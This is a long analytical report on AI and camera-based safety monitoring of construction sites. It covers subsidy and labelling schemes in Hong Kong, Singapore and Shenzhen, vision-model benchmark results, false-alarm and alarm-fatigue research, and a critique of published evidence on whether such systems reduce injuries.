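Hong Kong's Construction Innovation and Technology Fund has subsidised 4S on private sites since April 2023. In May 2024, the fund began to cover network upgrades, extra staff and maintenance as well as the devices. Later that year it opened to firms that rent out machines and tower cranes, which can each receive up to HK$7.5 million. According to the Development Bureau's reply, the latest injection, in 2026, was HK$1.4 billion, including HK$400 million from the Construction Industry Council. That money is not only for 4S, because the fund also pays for construction technology unrelated to monitoring.

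As of January 2026, the Construction Industry Council had pre-approved 43 alert products for mobile machines, 36 AI camera systems, 31 wearables or similar devices for workers, and 13 alert products for tower cranes.

A contractor can also apply for a label to display at the site entrance. The Construction Industry Council's *Application Guide for Smart Site Safety System (4S) Labelling Scheme* (2024) sets out the procedure, and Yuen's *Smart Site Safety System Labelling Scheme (4SLS) in HA Projects* (2024) explained to Housing Authority colleagues how to follow it. The contractor first assesses the site's risks and selects devices. The guide recommends three kinds for foundation work, four for a single tower and six for several towers. Inspectors from outside the project team then visit, follow their own route and ask for demonstrations. The label lasts a year, and the council can withdraw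 it after a surprise inspection.

Yuen told inspectors to check that each device exists and works. These checks may reveal little about daily use. If inspectors don't see enough workers wearing smartwatches, for example, they can instead look at the number of watches connected to the platform, or check that the site has enough spare watches and chargers. A site could therefore earn its label partly with watches that nobody is wearing. The platform is optional, but if a site has one, inspectors ask who is responsible for monitoring it, and Yuen called the system useless without such a person.

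The label also affects how often the government inspects a site. The Standard's *Carrots and sticks set in smart site system push* reported in 2024 that the authorities would step up daily inspections of sites without the label. This is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors if labelled sites are safer, but the label is evidence that a site has the equipment, and a site with working alarms can still have a dangerous scaffold.

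The government said that about 80% of Hong Kong's construction sites had installed 4S devices by August 2026. That figure does not show how many of the ten components each site has, and a site with little more than a crane alarm may well be counted. RTHK's *Hong Kong to enforce smart safety systems on sites* (2026) reported that 60% of the equipped sites had the label, which would be 48% of all sites. Two months earlier, the Development Bureau had said that about 60% of projects above HK$30 million had adopted the system and received labels. The two 60% figures may describe different groups of sites, or one may misreport the other.

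### Cameras in Singapore and tracking helmets in Shenzhen

According to *Big Brother wants you to wear your hard hat* (Barnard, 2024), Singapore has required video surveillance since June 2024 on construction sites with contracts worth S$5 million (about US$3.7 million) or more. The threshold is close to Hong Kong's, but the requirement is different. An ordinary camera can meet the Ministry of Manpower's minimum frame rate and resolution, so contractors appear to be required to film their sites but free to choose whether software analyses the footage. Barnard, however, calls the required cameras AI-enabled.

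A camera without such software would film the man at the open edge, but would help him only if somebody were watching the screen. Its footage would mostly be useful afterwards, to investigators or to a manager who wants to know who broke a rule. Barnard cites Zheng Keng Engineering & Construction as one of the contractors that have gone further, using the system to detect breaches and to work out when and where workers are most likely to break the rules.

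Singapore's public clients can add their own terms. The Land Transport Authority attaches its *Particular Specification Appendix B Safety, Health and Environment* (2026) to its contracts. It has a clause on closed-circuit television and Wi-Fi next to one on "behavioural based safety", an approach that tries to reduce accidents by observing and correcting what workers do.

In mainland China, Shenzhen's public works office assigns each worker a helmet that tracks its position using satellites, ultra-wideband radio and motion sensors, and that can call for help or signal an evacuation. According to 张 (2026), in the Shenzhen newspaper article *传统安全帽换上科技“新装” 深圳建筑工地开启智能安全管理新模式*, the helmets were in use on 60% of the office's projects by June 2026, with the rest due to follow in July. The system sends warnings about violations when supervision is thin, such as at midday and in the early hours.

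The office is open about its other uses for the data. The helmets record attendance automatically, and the live map of workers helps the office move labour to where a project needs it. Working hours, inspection routes and time spent in each area count towards managers' appraisals. Such monitoring of managers is unusual. The location data could reveal that a safety officer signed for an inspection he never made.

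Three projects in Shenzhen's Qianhai district, including a road with a utility tunnel, will also pilot Hong Kong's system, according to 香港中通社's *深圳前海引入香港安全智慧工地系統* (2026).

### Systems that contractors chose for themselves

In Britain, contractors can rent monitoring by the week. Barnard describes a site in Shetland where a man who took off his helmet was told over a loudspeaker to put his protective equipment back on. Kingdom Systems, the security firm that supplied the camera, could watch from Merseyside, 600 miles away. Its software also checks each worker for a helmet and a high-visibility vest at a "virtual gateway" on entry, and can send alerts to a manager's phone instead of a loudspeaker.

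A loudspeaker alert warns the worker immediately, though everyone else hears it too. An alert sent only to a manager's phone does not warn the worker, and the manager may be in a meeting when it arrives.

Kingdom charges about £275 a week for each camera mast and recommends three or four for a medium-sized site, which comes to £43,000 to £57,000 a year. The price includes access to security patrols, so a contractor already paying for security gets safety monitoring as an addition to the same service. The firm's director of service, Paul Worsley, estimated in 2024 that about three-quarters of British sites had security cameras but only about 5% used them to improve health and safety. This is a vendor's guess about its own market, and it is more than two years old. If it was roughly right, most of the cameras needed for hazard monitoring were already on British sites, and a contractor could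 start by changing the software.

Kingdom can also store workers' faces at their safety induction, with their signed agreement, and flag anyone on site whose face is not in the database. This makes it possible to identify workers by name, which a camera alone cannot do. Worsley called the law on facial recognition a grey area.

Balfour Beatty mounts its cameras on machines. Besides the British specification described earlier, the firm uses Caterpillar's detection system on American roadworks, where operators have to track passing traffic, other machines and people on foot at the same time. Jason Sikora, a construction manager at the firm, told Construction Dive that the aim is to give operators as much information as possible and leave the decision to them. This keeps responsibility clear, but the machine keeps moving until the operator reacts, and that delay accounted for most of the stopping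 distance in the loader example.

Two other big contractors use AI for safety without monitoring workers. In 2025, Skanska introduced Safety Sidekick, a chatbot that answers questions using the firm's safety manual, federal safety standards and data from past projects. Turner Construction's SafeT Coach is similar. When one superintendent asked it whether a vertical shaft counted as a confined space that needs a permit, it produced a flow chart for the decision and a checklist for the start of the day. These assistants help people plan work before a hazard exists, so they can influence decisions that cameras don't capture, such as where to land a pallet of blocks. However, they can't detect a missing guardrail unless someone reports it.

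These assistants typically err by giving a wrong answer rather than by failing to detect a person. Skanska trained its assistant to report when it has no information, and its safety staff review the material behind the answers, though the firm does not claim to have eliminated errors. Turner counts more than 25,000 interactions with its tool, but that count doesn't show whether people work more safely because of it.

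### A robot that inspects the site at night

Luleå University of Technology and the builder NCC tested automatic patrols by several drones and Spot, a four-legged robot, at a swimming pool under construction in northern Sweden. The patrols ran when no construction work was going on. Software analysed the sensor data and compiled a report for the site manager to read in the morning, along with a 3D model that staff could explore in virtual-reality glasses. Luleå University of Technology's *AI solution put to the test* (2026) describes the system as a way to find anything out of place before the next shift.

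Such a patrol would detect the missing guardrail on the fifth floor if the crew had left it off overnight, and the manager could have it refitted before anyone walked near the edge. It would miss hazards that arise during the shift, such as a rail removed at 10:00 and replaced at 10:30 or a man without a harness, but it would collect hardly any data about workers. That is a considerable advantage for workers who fear that the camera is there to watch them. The patrol also directs attention to the condition of the site, which is the contractor's responsibility.

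The researchers showed that they could automate every step from the patrol to the report, though the trial was not meant to develop a finished product. The university's account includes no figures on how many hazards the system found or missed. The industry fund that paid for the project also gave it an innovation award.

### Who pays, and what they want from the data

On public works in Hong Kong, the contractor installs the equipment and the taxpayer presumably covers most of the cost through the contract price. On private sites, the contractor pays, less any subsidy. British contractors rent their masts, and an industry development fund financed the Swedish trial. In each case, a client, a main contractor or an industry body pays. The subcontractors and workers who appear in the pictures are not the customers, so vendors have little commercial reason to ask them what the system should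 record or how soon it should delete the recordings.

Clients use the technology partly to supervise the contractor. In a circular to public works departments, the Development Bureau (2026) justifies new technology on grounds of safety, more efficient supervision and relief for stretched staff. Staffing was also a reason in Sweden, where NCC's production manager, Josefin Hermansson, said that firms struggle to recruit site managers because the responsibility puts many people off. A client short of supervisors can have one person monitor several sites on a screen. Whether workers benefit depends on whether this remote monitoring supplements the supervisor's visits or replaces them.

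The Development Bureau also recently began requiring its resident site staff and contractors' frontline staff to wear body cameras during inspections on all public works contracts. Its stated purposes for the footage include quality control and progress monitoring as well as safety.

Regulators need records for enforcement but not for alarms, which only have to go off in time, so the Buildings Department can do without records. Hong Kong's Labour Department has used drones since October 2025 to photograph sites and build 3D models of them, which help it inspect sites, investigate accidents and collect evidence. It has also begun to use handheld scanners where drones cannot fly. Its evidence may well count against the contractor, whereas the contractor's own cameras more often record workers.

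Regulators can also give contractors new reasons to film. After a deadly fire in the Tai Po district, Hong Kong moved to ban smoking on all construction sites. The "reasonable steps" expected of contractors to enforce the ban include closed-circuit television, according to *‘All reasonable steps’ for site smoking ban include CCTV, cigarette storage* (Yu, 2026). Banning smoking on a site full of flammable material is a safety measure, but it also restricts what workers do on their breaks. Cameras used to enforce the ban have to cover the places where workers take those breaks.

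Main contractors have the most varied motives. They want to reduce accidents and satisfy clients and inspectors, and they can use the same equipment to save money. Kingdom's cameras can detect mud on the road outside a site, so the contractor pays for a road sweeper only when it needs one, and Shenzhen's helmets help managers allocate labour. Adam Latourelle of the American builders' association ABC said in EHS Today's *Proactive Safety Technology Protects Construction Workers* (2026) that technology is "no longer simply a tool for improving productivity" but is becoming essential to safety programmes. Many contractors probably bought it to improve productivity, and they have no reason to stop using it for that when they add a safety function.

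Insurers that cover injuries also benefit if accidents fall, so they might offer lower premiums to sites with monitoring. They could also use footage to dispute a claim, for example by showing that an injured worker had not attached his harness. Footage of the crew removing the guardrail an hour earlier would help the worker's case, but he would have to know it exists and obtain it before the contractor deletes it.

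Some of the demand is for records of individual workers. When a legislator asked in June 2026 about reports that workers were evading smart devices, the Development Bureau replied that such cases were uncommon and pointed to an industry scheme that records the safety performance of frontline staff. Workers who do well under the scheme receive praise, and those whose behaviour needs improvement have to attend a course outside working hours.

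## How often are the systems wrong, and what do false alarms cost?

If a worker can be sent on a course outside working hours because of a camera's record, it matters how often the record is wrong. That depends partly on the hazard, since detecting helmets at a gate is easier for software than assessing a scaffold. It also depends on how rare the hazard is. When a hazard is rare, a system that makes thousands of checks a day can be right nearly every time and still send out far more false alarms than true ones.

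### A test on photographs from more than 50 locations

*SAFEBUILD-BENCH* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 vision-language models on photographs from real safety inspections. The researchers chose about 3,000 photographs from more than 100,000 taken at over 50 construction locations between July and November 2025. Safety experts then labelled each one with its main hazard, or with none, following Chinese construction rules.

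In the first task, which had 2,200 questions, the model had to pick the main hazard from four options. The wrong options were hazards that people often confuse with the right one, such as a fault on a different type of scaffold. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 55.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The second task had 1,114 questions and required the model to describe the hazard in its own words or confirm that there was none. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus did best, and was right 79.9% of the time about whether a hazard was present. GPT-4o graded the answers. In a check of 60 answers, its grades on the hazard matched those of human reviewers about nine times in ten, roughly as often as the reviewers' grades matched each other.

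| Model | Picked the right hazard from four (%) | Correctly judged whether there was a hazard (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.7 | 72.6 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 55.8 | 67.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 40.3 | 79.9 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.3 | 64.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 66.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 33.8 | 55.8 | 43.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 30.1 |

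The other eight models (three more from the Qwen family, two GLM models, Gemma 3, InternVL3 and MiniCPM-V 4.5) scored between 38.6 and 51.4 overall. The overall score is an average that also includes the quality of the written description and a measure that gives rare hazards the same weight as common ones, so Kimi's 60.7 does not mean it was right 60.7% of the time.

A system on sale today would probably do better. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released much stronger models since, and the researchers did not train any of the 15 models for the task. They also deliberately made the test hard by favouring photographs that had confused a small model. Some of the labels are debatable too. Reviewers rechecked 60 of Gemini's errors and kept the experts' label in 47 cases, so about a fifth of those errors may have been mistakes in the benchmark.

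On the other hand, an inspector probably points the camera at whatever looks wrong, while a camera on a mast films everything from a distance. In the first task, the models also chose from four options, one of which was correct.

Scores for the same model also varied from month to month, typically by 8 to 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46.4% on the July photographs, 54.6% on October's and 47.3% on November's. Some of this is chance, because October had only 66 questions, and a score near 50% on that many could easily be off by six points either way. But Cui and colleagues still found the variation when they compared only the kinds of hazard that appeared throughout. A contractor who tests a system for a few weeks in summer may therefore get a poor idea of how it will do in the autumn, when the light, the weather and the stage of the building have changed.

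The models did better on hazards with a distinctive object, such as a crane lifting a load, than on hazards that depended on a small structural difference or an unwritten rule. Their descriptions often failed on barriers and guardrails, which protect workers near open edges from falls.

Two models with similar scores can make opposite mistakes, and the paper's breakdown of bad descriptions shows how much mistakes can differ between models. Kimi K2.5 failed badly on 304 of the 1,114 photographs. It reported a hazard in a safe scene in about 94 of those, and described a plausible hazard that did not meet the experts' criteria in about 158. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B failed on 495, and in about 350 of those it missed a real hazard, often by answering that the scene was safe. In the multiple-choice task, models also frequently chose a hazard when the right answer was that there was none.

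Without cameras, sites rely on inspections by people, who also miss hazards. Sahraoui cites estimates that up to 57% of hazards on construction sites go unrecognised. That figure and the benchmark scores come from different tests, so they cannot be used to judge whether the models are better or worse than a safety officer.

### What "95% accurate" can mean

DroneDeploy, whose software analyses images of construction sites, claims 95% accuracy for its hazard detection. That is much higher than the best score of 55.8%, possibly because the two figures measure different things.

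A high accuracy figure is quite plausible for a narrow task. The detector that Adil and colleagues trained to find workers and machines had an average recall of 88.4% and precision of 89.0%. It found 98.1% of graders and 87.5% of workers, but only 73.6% of dump trucks. It was tested on held-out images from the same public collections as its training images, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar site. After finding a worker and a truck, a monitoring system must still determine whether the worker is in danger.

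"Accuracy" also has several meanings. In statistics, it is the share of all judgements that are correct, including judgements that there is no hazard. If one image in a thousand shows a hazard, a system that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. A vendor might instead mean precision, which doesn't count missed hazards, or recall, which doesn't count false alarms.

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how often hazards appear in the images. Suppose a system reports 95% of hazards and raises an alarm on 5% of safe images. If half of the test images show hazards, 95% of its alerts will be correct. On a site where one image in a thousand shows a hazard, only about 2% of its alerts will be correct. A buyer therefore needs to know the recall, the number of false alarms per camera per day, and what kind of site the figures come from.

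### Why most alerts can be false

The following numbers are invented but not extreme. A site has 20 cameras, and the software checks an image from each every ten seconds over a ten-hour day. That makes 72,000 checks, of which 72 show a real hazard. The software flags 90% of the hazardous images (its recall) and 1% of the safe ones.

| | Checks | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 72 | 65 | 7 |
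| No hazard | 71,928 | 719 | 71,209 |
| Total | 72,000 | 784 | 71,216 |

Only 65 of the 784 alerts are correct, a precision of about 8%. The general formula is

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of checks that show a hazard, *r* the recall and *f* the share of safe checks that raise an alarm. When hazards are rare, *f* matters far more than *r*. Perfect recall would raise the precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false alarms from 1% of safe checks to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

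A supervisor on this site would get an alert every 46 seconds, and about 11 in 12 would be false. Spending half a minute on each alert would take six and a half hours of the day.

A persistence filter could reduce false alarms by requiring three detections in a row before sending an alert. If errors were independent, the chance of three consecutive false detections would be 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million, and the site would get about one false alert every two weeks. Even then, the filter would miss some real hazards. A hazard that lasted for exactly three checks would trigger an alert 73% of the time, compared with 99.9% if one detection were enough. A hazard that lasted less than 20 seconds could never trigger one.

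But errors tend to persist, as when glare hides a helmet. If the software mistakes a tarpaulin at the slab edge for a person all day, that one camera produces 3,600 false detections, and the three-in-a-row rule stops only the first two. The software could treat an unbroken run of detections as a single alert. But whenever somebody walks in front of the tarpaulin, or a passing cloud lets the software briefly classify it correctly, a new run begins and triggers another alert.

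Someone on site can fix this by moving the tarpaulin or by setting the software to ignore that part of the image. The second fix is quicker, but the software will then also miss a real person standing there.

### Counting errors on a working site

A contractor can measure precision in a week by having someone check every alert, but recall takes far more work to measure. In the example, the system missed seven hazards in the 71,216 checks that raised no alert, or about one in 10,000. A person reviewing the images from those checks at five seconds each would need about 14 hours to find one miss.

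A cheaper method is to stage hazards, for instance by having a volunteer walk past each camera without a helmet, in a place where nothing can fall on him. This tests whether the system works at all, but it probably overstates how well the system detects real hazards, because a volunteer in good light and in full view is easier to detect than a man half hidden by a stack of plasterboard.

Long daily use would help show how often these systems are wrong, but many have not had it. Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 research papers on systems that monitor or assist workers in various industries in *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety*. They note that industry's adoption of advanced AI remains fairly limited beyond pilot projects. They also found that researchers who propose such systems pay much less attention to some of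 the new risks they bring than to others.

### What people do when alarms are frequent

Frequent alarms lead to *alarm fatigue*, in which people stop responding because they have learned that alarms rarely matter. *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings* (Chan, Louis and Albert, 2020) cites earlier research showing that workers may ignore a genuine alarm or switch the device off, and that an unnecessary alarm can distract someone who is already getting out of the way. Proximity alerts also compete for attention with reversing beepers, gas alarms and emergency sirens.

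Researchers cannot safely test on a real site whether people ignore a reversing truck, so Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021), at Texas A&M University, used virtual reality in *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*. Each of 32 students wore a headset and used a real broom to sweep simulated debris off a road while a simulated street-sweeping machine drove back and forth behind them, beeping as it approached. The researchers had told the students to watch out for vehicles, and the headset recorded whether they looked round. Once a student had failed to check the sweeper more than 11 times, it drove at them. Students who did not get out of the way experienced a simulated collision, with crash sounds and vibration in the hand controllers.

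Within about 20 minutes, 24 of the 32 students had an accident. They had looked round on only 38% of the sweeper's approaches. As the session went on, students tended to let the machine come closer before they checked it. Most of the students who had accidents told the researchers that they had stopped looking because they were concentrating on the debris and thought the vehicles were moving normally.

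A week later, those 24 students checked on 70% of approaches. The eight who had avoided an accident the first time went from 71% to 78%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers credit the shock of the accident. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of equally inattentive students who repeated the task without having had an accident, and people who do unusually badly on a first attempt tend to improve on a second anyway. Ten of the 24 had another accident in the second session.

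Students might behave differently from people who work near machines every day, so the group repeated the experiment with construction workers. *Virtual accident curb risk habituation in workers by restoring sensory responses* (Kim, Grégoire and colleagues, 2023) analysed 31 workers from an American company. This time, from the tenth approach on, the sweeper drove at anyone who had failed to check it on three of its last five approaches. Twenty of the 31 workers had the virtual accident. Before it, they took longer and longer to look round. A week later they checked much more often, and their reactions no longer slowed during the session.

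The researchers also measured electrical activity in the brain and got usable recordings from 19 workers. Each worker sat and listened to 200 reversing beeps and 200 control sounds of the same loudness, before the first virtual-reality session and again after the second. Before the training, one early brain response that the researchers link to automatic attention was weaker for the beeps than for the control sounds. After the training, the difference was no longer significant. The researchers concluded that months or years on real sites had dulled the workers' response to the beep and that one virtual accident had largely restored it.

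That is a strong conclusion to draw from 19 people. The control sound was also a kind of white noise, and anyone might respond differently to a beep than to a hiss. Texas A&M Stories' *Can virtual reality and AI help construction workers avoid accidents?* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Kim and his collaborators addressed this point by comparing construction workers with people who had never worked in the industry. The workers' brains still registered the alarm at a basic sensory level, but repeated exposure appeared to have reduced the attention they gave it as a warning.

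The team has also followed workers back to live highway sites after the virtual training. The workers spent more time looking towards approaching traffic than before, which Kim regards as evidence that the training changes real-world behaviour. But they may have looked up more often because they knew researchers were observing them, and the extra looking would have to last for months to make much difference to injuries.

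Most of the alarms in these experiments were correct in the ordinary sense. The sweeper was approaching each time the beeper sounded, but it stopped (7.5 metres away in the 2023 version) and turned back. People became used to alarms that were correct but had no consequences. A worker cannot easily tell a false alarm from a correct one about a loader that always stops in time, so even a perfect detector could cause alarm fatigue.

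The experiments also tested people on foot who heard a beep, not supervisors who received phone messages. But a supervisor who has opened 11 useless clips in a row has at least as much reason to wait until the evening to open the twelfth.

Kim, Yan and colleagues, in *Road Construction Workers' Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness*, examined which personality traits go with getting used to alarms. The 2023 paper suggests that safety managers could use the simulation to find workers who are prone to this and give them tailored training. The training might help, but a firm could also use the results to decide whom to keep. Since 20 out of 31 workers stopped checking within a single session, the problem is probably the alarm more than a few inattentive people.

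### Fewer alarms, and the hazards they miss

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the confidence threshold for reporting a hazard. Suppose that in the 20-camera example, a higher threshold cuts false alarms to 0.1% of safe checks but also lowers recall to 75%. The site would then get 126 alerts a day, of which 54 are correct, instead of 784 with 65 correct. It would also miss 18 of the 72 hazards instead of 7.

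Adil and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added detector results to their questions. For their best model, Gemma 3 4B, precision rose from 24.5% to 60.1%, while recall fell from 57.0% to 43.7%. For every 100 real hazards, adding the detector results cut false alarms from about 176 to about 29, but also cut the number of hazards found from 57 to 44. GPT-4o drafted the labels in this test and one trained annotator corrected them, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

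Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how people respond to the alerts. The share of hazards acted on is the recall multiplied by the chance that someone responds. If a supervisor responds to 30% of alerts from the noisy version and 60% from the quiet one, the first leads to action on 17% of hazards and the second on 26%. The quiet version protects more people even though it misses more hazards. If the supervisor responds to every alert, the noisy version is better. A firm can find out which case applies by recording how many alerts staff act on. It should also keep recording after false alarms have fallen, since people may rely too heavily on a system they think is accurate.

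The threshold can differ by hazard. A false alarm about a missing helmet wastes only a few seconds, but so many people pass the cameras that these alarms can swamp all the others. Alerts about people under suspended loads are rarer, and missing one may kill somebody, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms there.

#### A person who checks first

A firm can have someone check the image before sending an alert to the site. Suppose a reviewer in the 20-camera example confirms 95% of the real hazards and rejects 95% of the false alarms. About 62 correct alerts and 36 false ones get through, which raises the precision from 8% to 63% and loses only about three more real hazards. The review would also keep many mistaken records out of workers' files.

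The reviewer would have to keep up that standard for hours while rejecting 11 of every 12 images, and that kind of work leads to alarm fatigue. Human review is also too slow for proximity alerts, but it is fast enough for hazards that persist, such as a missing guardrail.

The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers recommends using a larger vision-language model to check alarms, which it could do faster and without tiring. The benchmark results are a reason to test this carefully, because a model that tends to report hazards in safe scenes will be poor at rejecting false alarms.

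#### Warnings only for workers who have not looked

Many alerts are correct but useless. A labourer guiding a dump truck into position already knows it is there, so an alarm every few seconds gives him no new information. Chan and colleagues designed a system that sounds only if a worker is close to a hazard and facing away from it. A satellite receiver on the helmet tracks the worker's position, and a motion sensor tracks the direction of his head. The system then uses a computer model of the site to check whether the hazard lies within a 120-degree cone in front of him.

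They first tried the rule in a simulation in which a worker carried material from a building to an excavator while a dump truck circled the site. When the worker had looked at the truck, the system muted the alarm for ten seconds. This cut redundant alarms by over 77% compared with a system that used distance alone.

They then built the device and tested it mostly in a parking lot, using a kerb to represent the edge of a building and a reversing car to represent heavy machinery. They repeated each scenario three times, and the alarm went off when it should have. These trials show that the hardware works but are too few to give an error rate. The satellite receiver was accurate only to about 3 metres, and the warning distance at the kerb was 4 metres. On a real slab, the receiver might place a worker at the edge safely in the middle of the floor.

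The rule's main weakness is that it assumes a worker who looks at a vehicle is aware of it. The sensor tracks the head and not the eyes, so a worker who is facing a truck but reading his phone counts as having looked. Even if he does look, what he saw may soon be out of date, because a loader reversing at 10 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in the ten seconds for which the alarm stays silent. The students in the virtual road experiment had often seen the sweeper and decided it was harmless, and many of them were wrong.

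The system also depends on someone entering each fixed hazard into the site model beforehand. If a crew removes a guardrail and nobody updates the model, a worker who walks to that edge gets no warning, whichever way he is facing. And the system has to track where each worker is looking, which is more intimate than anything a camera on a mast normally records.

#### A different signal, or a different route

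Changing the signal may help people notice it. Yang and Roofigari-Esfahan (2023), in *Vibrotactile Alerting to Prevent Accidents in Highway Construction Work Zones*, built vibrating alerts into safety vests and found that people reacted 43.6% faster to them than to sound. A worker on foot who needs 1.5 seconds to react to a siren would save about 0.65 seconds, in which the same loader covers 1.8 metres. Vibration also works in heavy noise, but it may lose its effect after 50 false alarms. Kim and colleagues suggest using several alarm sounds in random order so that workers do not get used to any one of them, though their experiment did not test this.

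A contractor can also reduce alarms by changing the site. If a fenced walkway keeps people at least 10 metres from the loader's route, a 5-metre proximity alert will seldom sound, and when it does, someone is probably on the wrong side of the fence. The detector works as before, so the fence causes no additional misses. But a cramped city site may not have room for it, and the labourer who guides the truck still has to work on the vehicle side of the fence.

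## Do these systems reduce injuries?

Even a correct alert that somebody notices may not prevent an injury. If a worker is standing at an open edge, the alert has to arrive before he falls, and someone has to get him away from the edge or put the rail back. Even then, the alert prevents an injury only if he would otherwise have fallen. Few people who stand at an open edge fall, so a site using the system can correct hundreds of violations without preventing an injury.

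Claims that monitoring works rest on different measures, including detection accuracy, safety violations and recorded injuries. High detection accuracy means that the software notices hazards. A drop in violations means that people behaved differently in front of the cameras, or that someone counted violations differently. Recorded injuries are a more direct measure of safety, but they also fall when work slows down, when a building's most dangerous phase ends, or when people stop reporting them. To separate the system's effect from these other causes, researchers need to compare monitored sites with similar unmonitored ones over the same months.

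Much of the research measures only how accurate the systems are. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Construction Health and Safety Management* (Gbiengu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 181 papers published up to July 2025. Its three research questions were about publication trends, the uses and accuracy of AI, and future research, not about how many injuries AI prevented. *An Evaluation of the Technologies Used for the Real-Time Monitoring* (2024), a review of 40 studies on the risk of falls from height, discusses nine systems that used cameras to check for harnesses. Only three of them could warn a worker who wasn't wearing one.

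Waleed Umer of Northumbria University in England has made the same complaint. He told CNBC that many studies so far have examined what a model can spot rather than whether it prevents injuries, according to 凤凰网's *AI走进工地* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's report.

### The standard of proof

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews evidence on health care, sets a demanding standard for showing that a safety measure works. Its 2018 review, *Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers*, accepted three kinds of study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the measure at random. A controlled before-and-after study compares the change in injuries in a group that got the measure with the change in a group that did not. An interrupted time series compares repeated injury counts from before and after the measure began to see whether the level or trend shifted at that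 point.

Cochrane searched the literature up to April 2017 and found 17 eligible studies, none of them randomised. It rated all the evidence as very low quality, mainly because other changes at the same time as the safety measures might have affected the results.

Many ordinary safety measures do badly by this standard. Nine studies of new regulations gave such inconsistent results that Cochrane could not tell whether the regulations had helped. Inspections are the closest human equivalent of a monitoring camera. The only qualifying study of them found almost no change in injuries, but its margin of error was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

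The more promising results came from measures inside individual companies: a safety campaign with several components, a drug-free workplace programme, and subsidies for safer scaffolding. In the scaffolding study, the subsidised firms' rate of injuries from falls went from 3.89 times the other firms' rate to 0.93 times. However, the final ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.30 and 2.91, and firms with an unusually bad record tend to improve even without a subsidy.

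A contractor who required trial evidence for every safety measure would therefore have to doubt training courses and inspections as well as cameras. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a later review covering all industries, reports criticism that Cochrane's method is inflexible and takes too little account of context. The criticism has some merit, since a building may be finished before researchers have collected enough data. But Cochrane's minimum standard is not extreme, because a firm could meet it with regular injury counts from before and after installation, preferably with the same counts from sites without the system.

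### What ConstructAI measured

*ConstructAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a leading AI conference, reports some of the most striking figures for a working system. The system has run on more than 40 construction sites in China. Helmet cameras stream what is in front of each worker, and fixed cameras and drones add other views. A small model on site checks for urgent hazards, while a larger one in the cloud writes a report that gives the hazard, the rule broken and the correction required. The worker gets a short explanation on a phone or helmet display, sometimes with a training video. A manager gets a task that stays open until new footage or a photograph shows that the hazard is gone.

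| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations recorded | 929 | 1,200 |
| Violations corrected | 21 (2.3%) | 910 (75.8%) |
| Average delay before correction | About 340 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Repeat violations | Not available | "Reduced by 45%" |
| Incidents per 1,000 worker-hours | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Hours spent on inspection per year | About 12,000 | About 4,800 |

The rise in corrected violations is the most impressive result, but the starting figure of 2.3% is suspiciously low, since it is hard to believe that sites left 98% of known violations uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues say the figure reflects poor traceability and accountability, which suggests that many corrections went unrecorded. When a foreman tells a worker to clip on his harness and he does, nobody on most sites writes it down. ConstructAI opens a task for each violation and closes it when there is evidence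 of a correction, so corrections like this are now counted. Part of the increase is probably real, because an alert within ten seconds lets someone act while the violation is still going on, but the paper's figures don't show how large that part is.

A bigger problem is that the paper gives two different accounts of the 929 violations. The introduction describes them as cases that ConstructAI "automatically recorded", involving 168 workers in Suzhou, Shenzhen and Changzhou, each with video from the worker's own helmet. A later table gives 929 as the total under traditional inspection, before deployment. Unless two separate counts happened to match, one description is wrong. If ConstructAI recorded the 929 cases, the "before" column does not describe sites without it, and the comparison may be between an early phase of the system and a later one.

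The paper is also inconsistent about whether violations rose or fell. It presents the increase from 929 to 1,200 as a sign of better detection, but elsewhere credits the system with reducing violations by over 40%. Both could be true if the system monitored many more hours of work in the second period, but the paper doesn't give the hours or the number of workers for either count. It gives no starting figure for the 45% cut in repeat violations.

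The incident rate looks most like evidence on injuries, so its size matters. Converted to the 200,000 hours that the recordable injury rate uses, the rate before deployment was

5.7 × 200,000 / 1,000 = 1,140 incidents per 100 workers a year

or more than 11 for every worker. American construction employers reported 2.0 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2025. The rate after deployment, 3.7, converts to 740 per 100 workers. These cannot be recordable injuries.

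The paper calls them "safety incidents" in one place and apparently "minor injury incidents" in another, without defining either. They may include near misses and scratches. The unit may also be wrong. A rate of 5.7 per million hours would be about 1.1 per 100 workers, which is quite ordinary. In either case, a reader cannot tell whether the system prevented any serious injuries.

Even with a clear definition, the 35% drop would be hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group and report only one figure from before and one from after. The study would not have qualified for Cochrane's review. Inspection hours also fell by 60%, and if inspectors used to log minor incidents, fewer hours would reduce the number recorded. The researchers were not independent either, since one works for Huafeng Technology, where the first of the paper's two case studies took place.

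The figures support the claim that a system of this kind can get managers to deal with recorded hazards quickly and document that they did. This is useful on a site where reports used to be filed and ignored, but it is far from evidence that the system reduces injuries.

### An edge alarm in Bangkok

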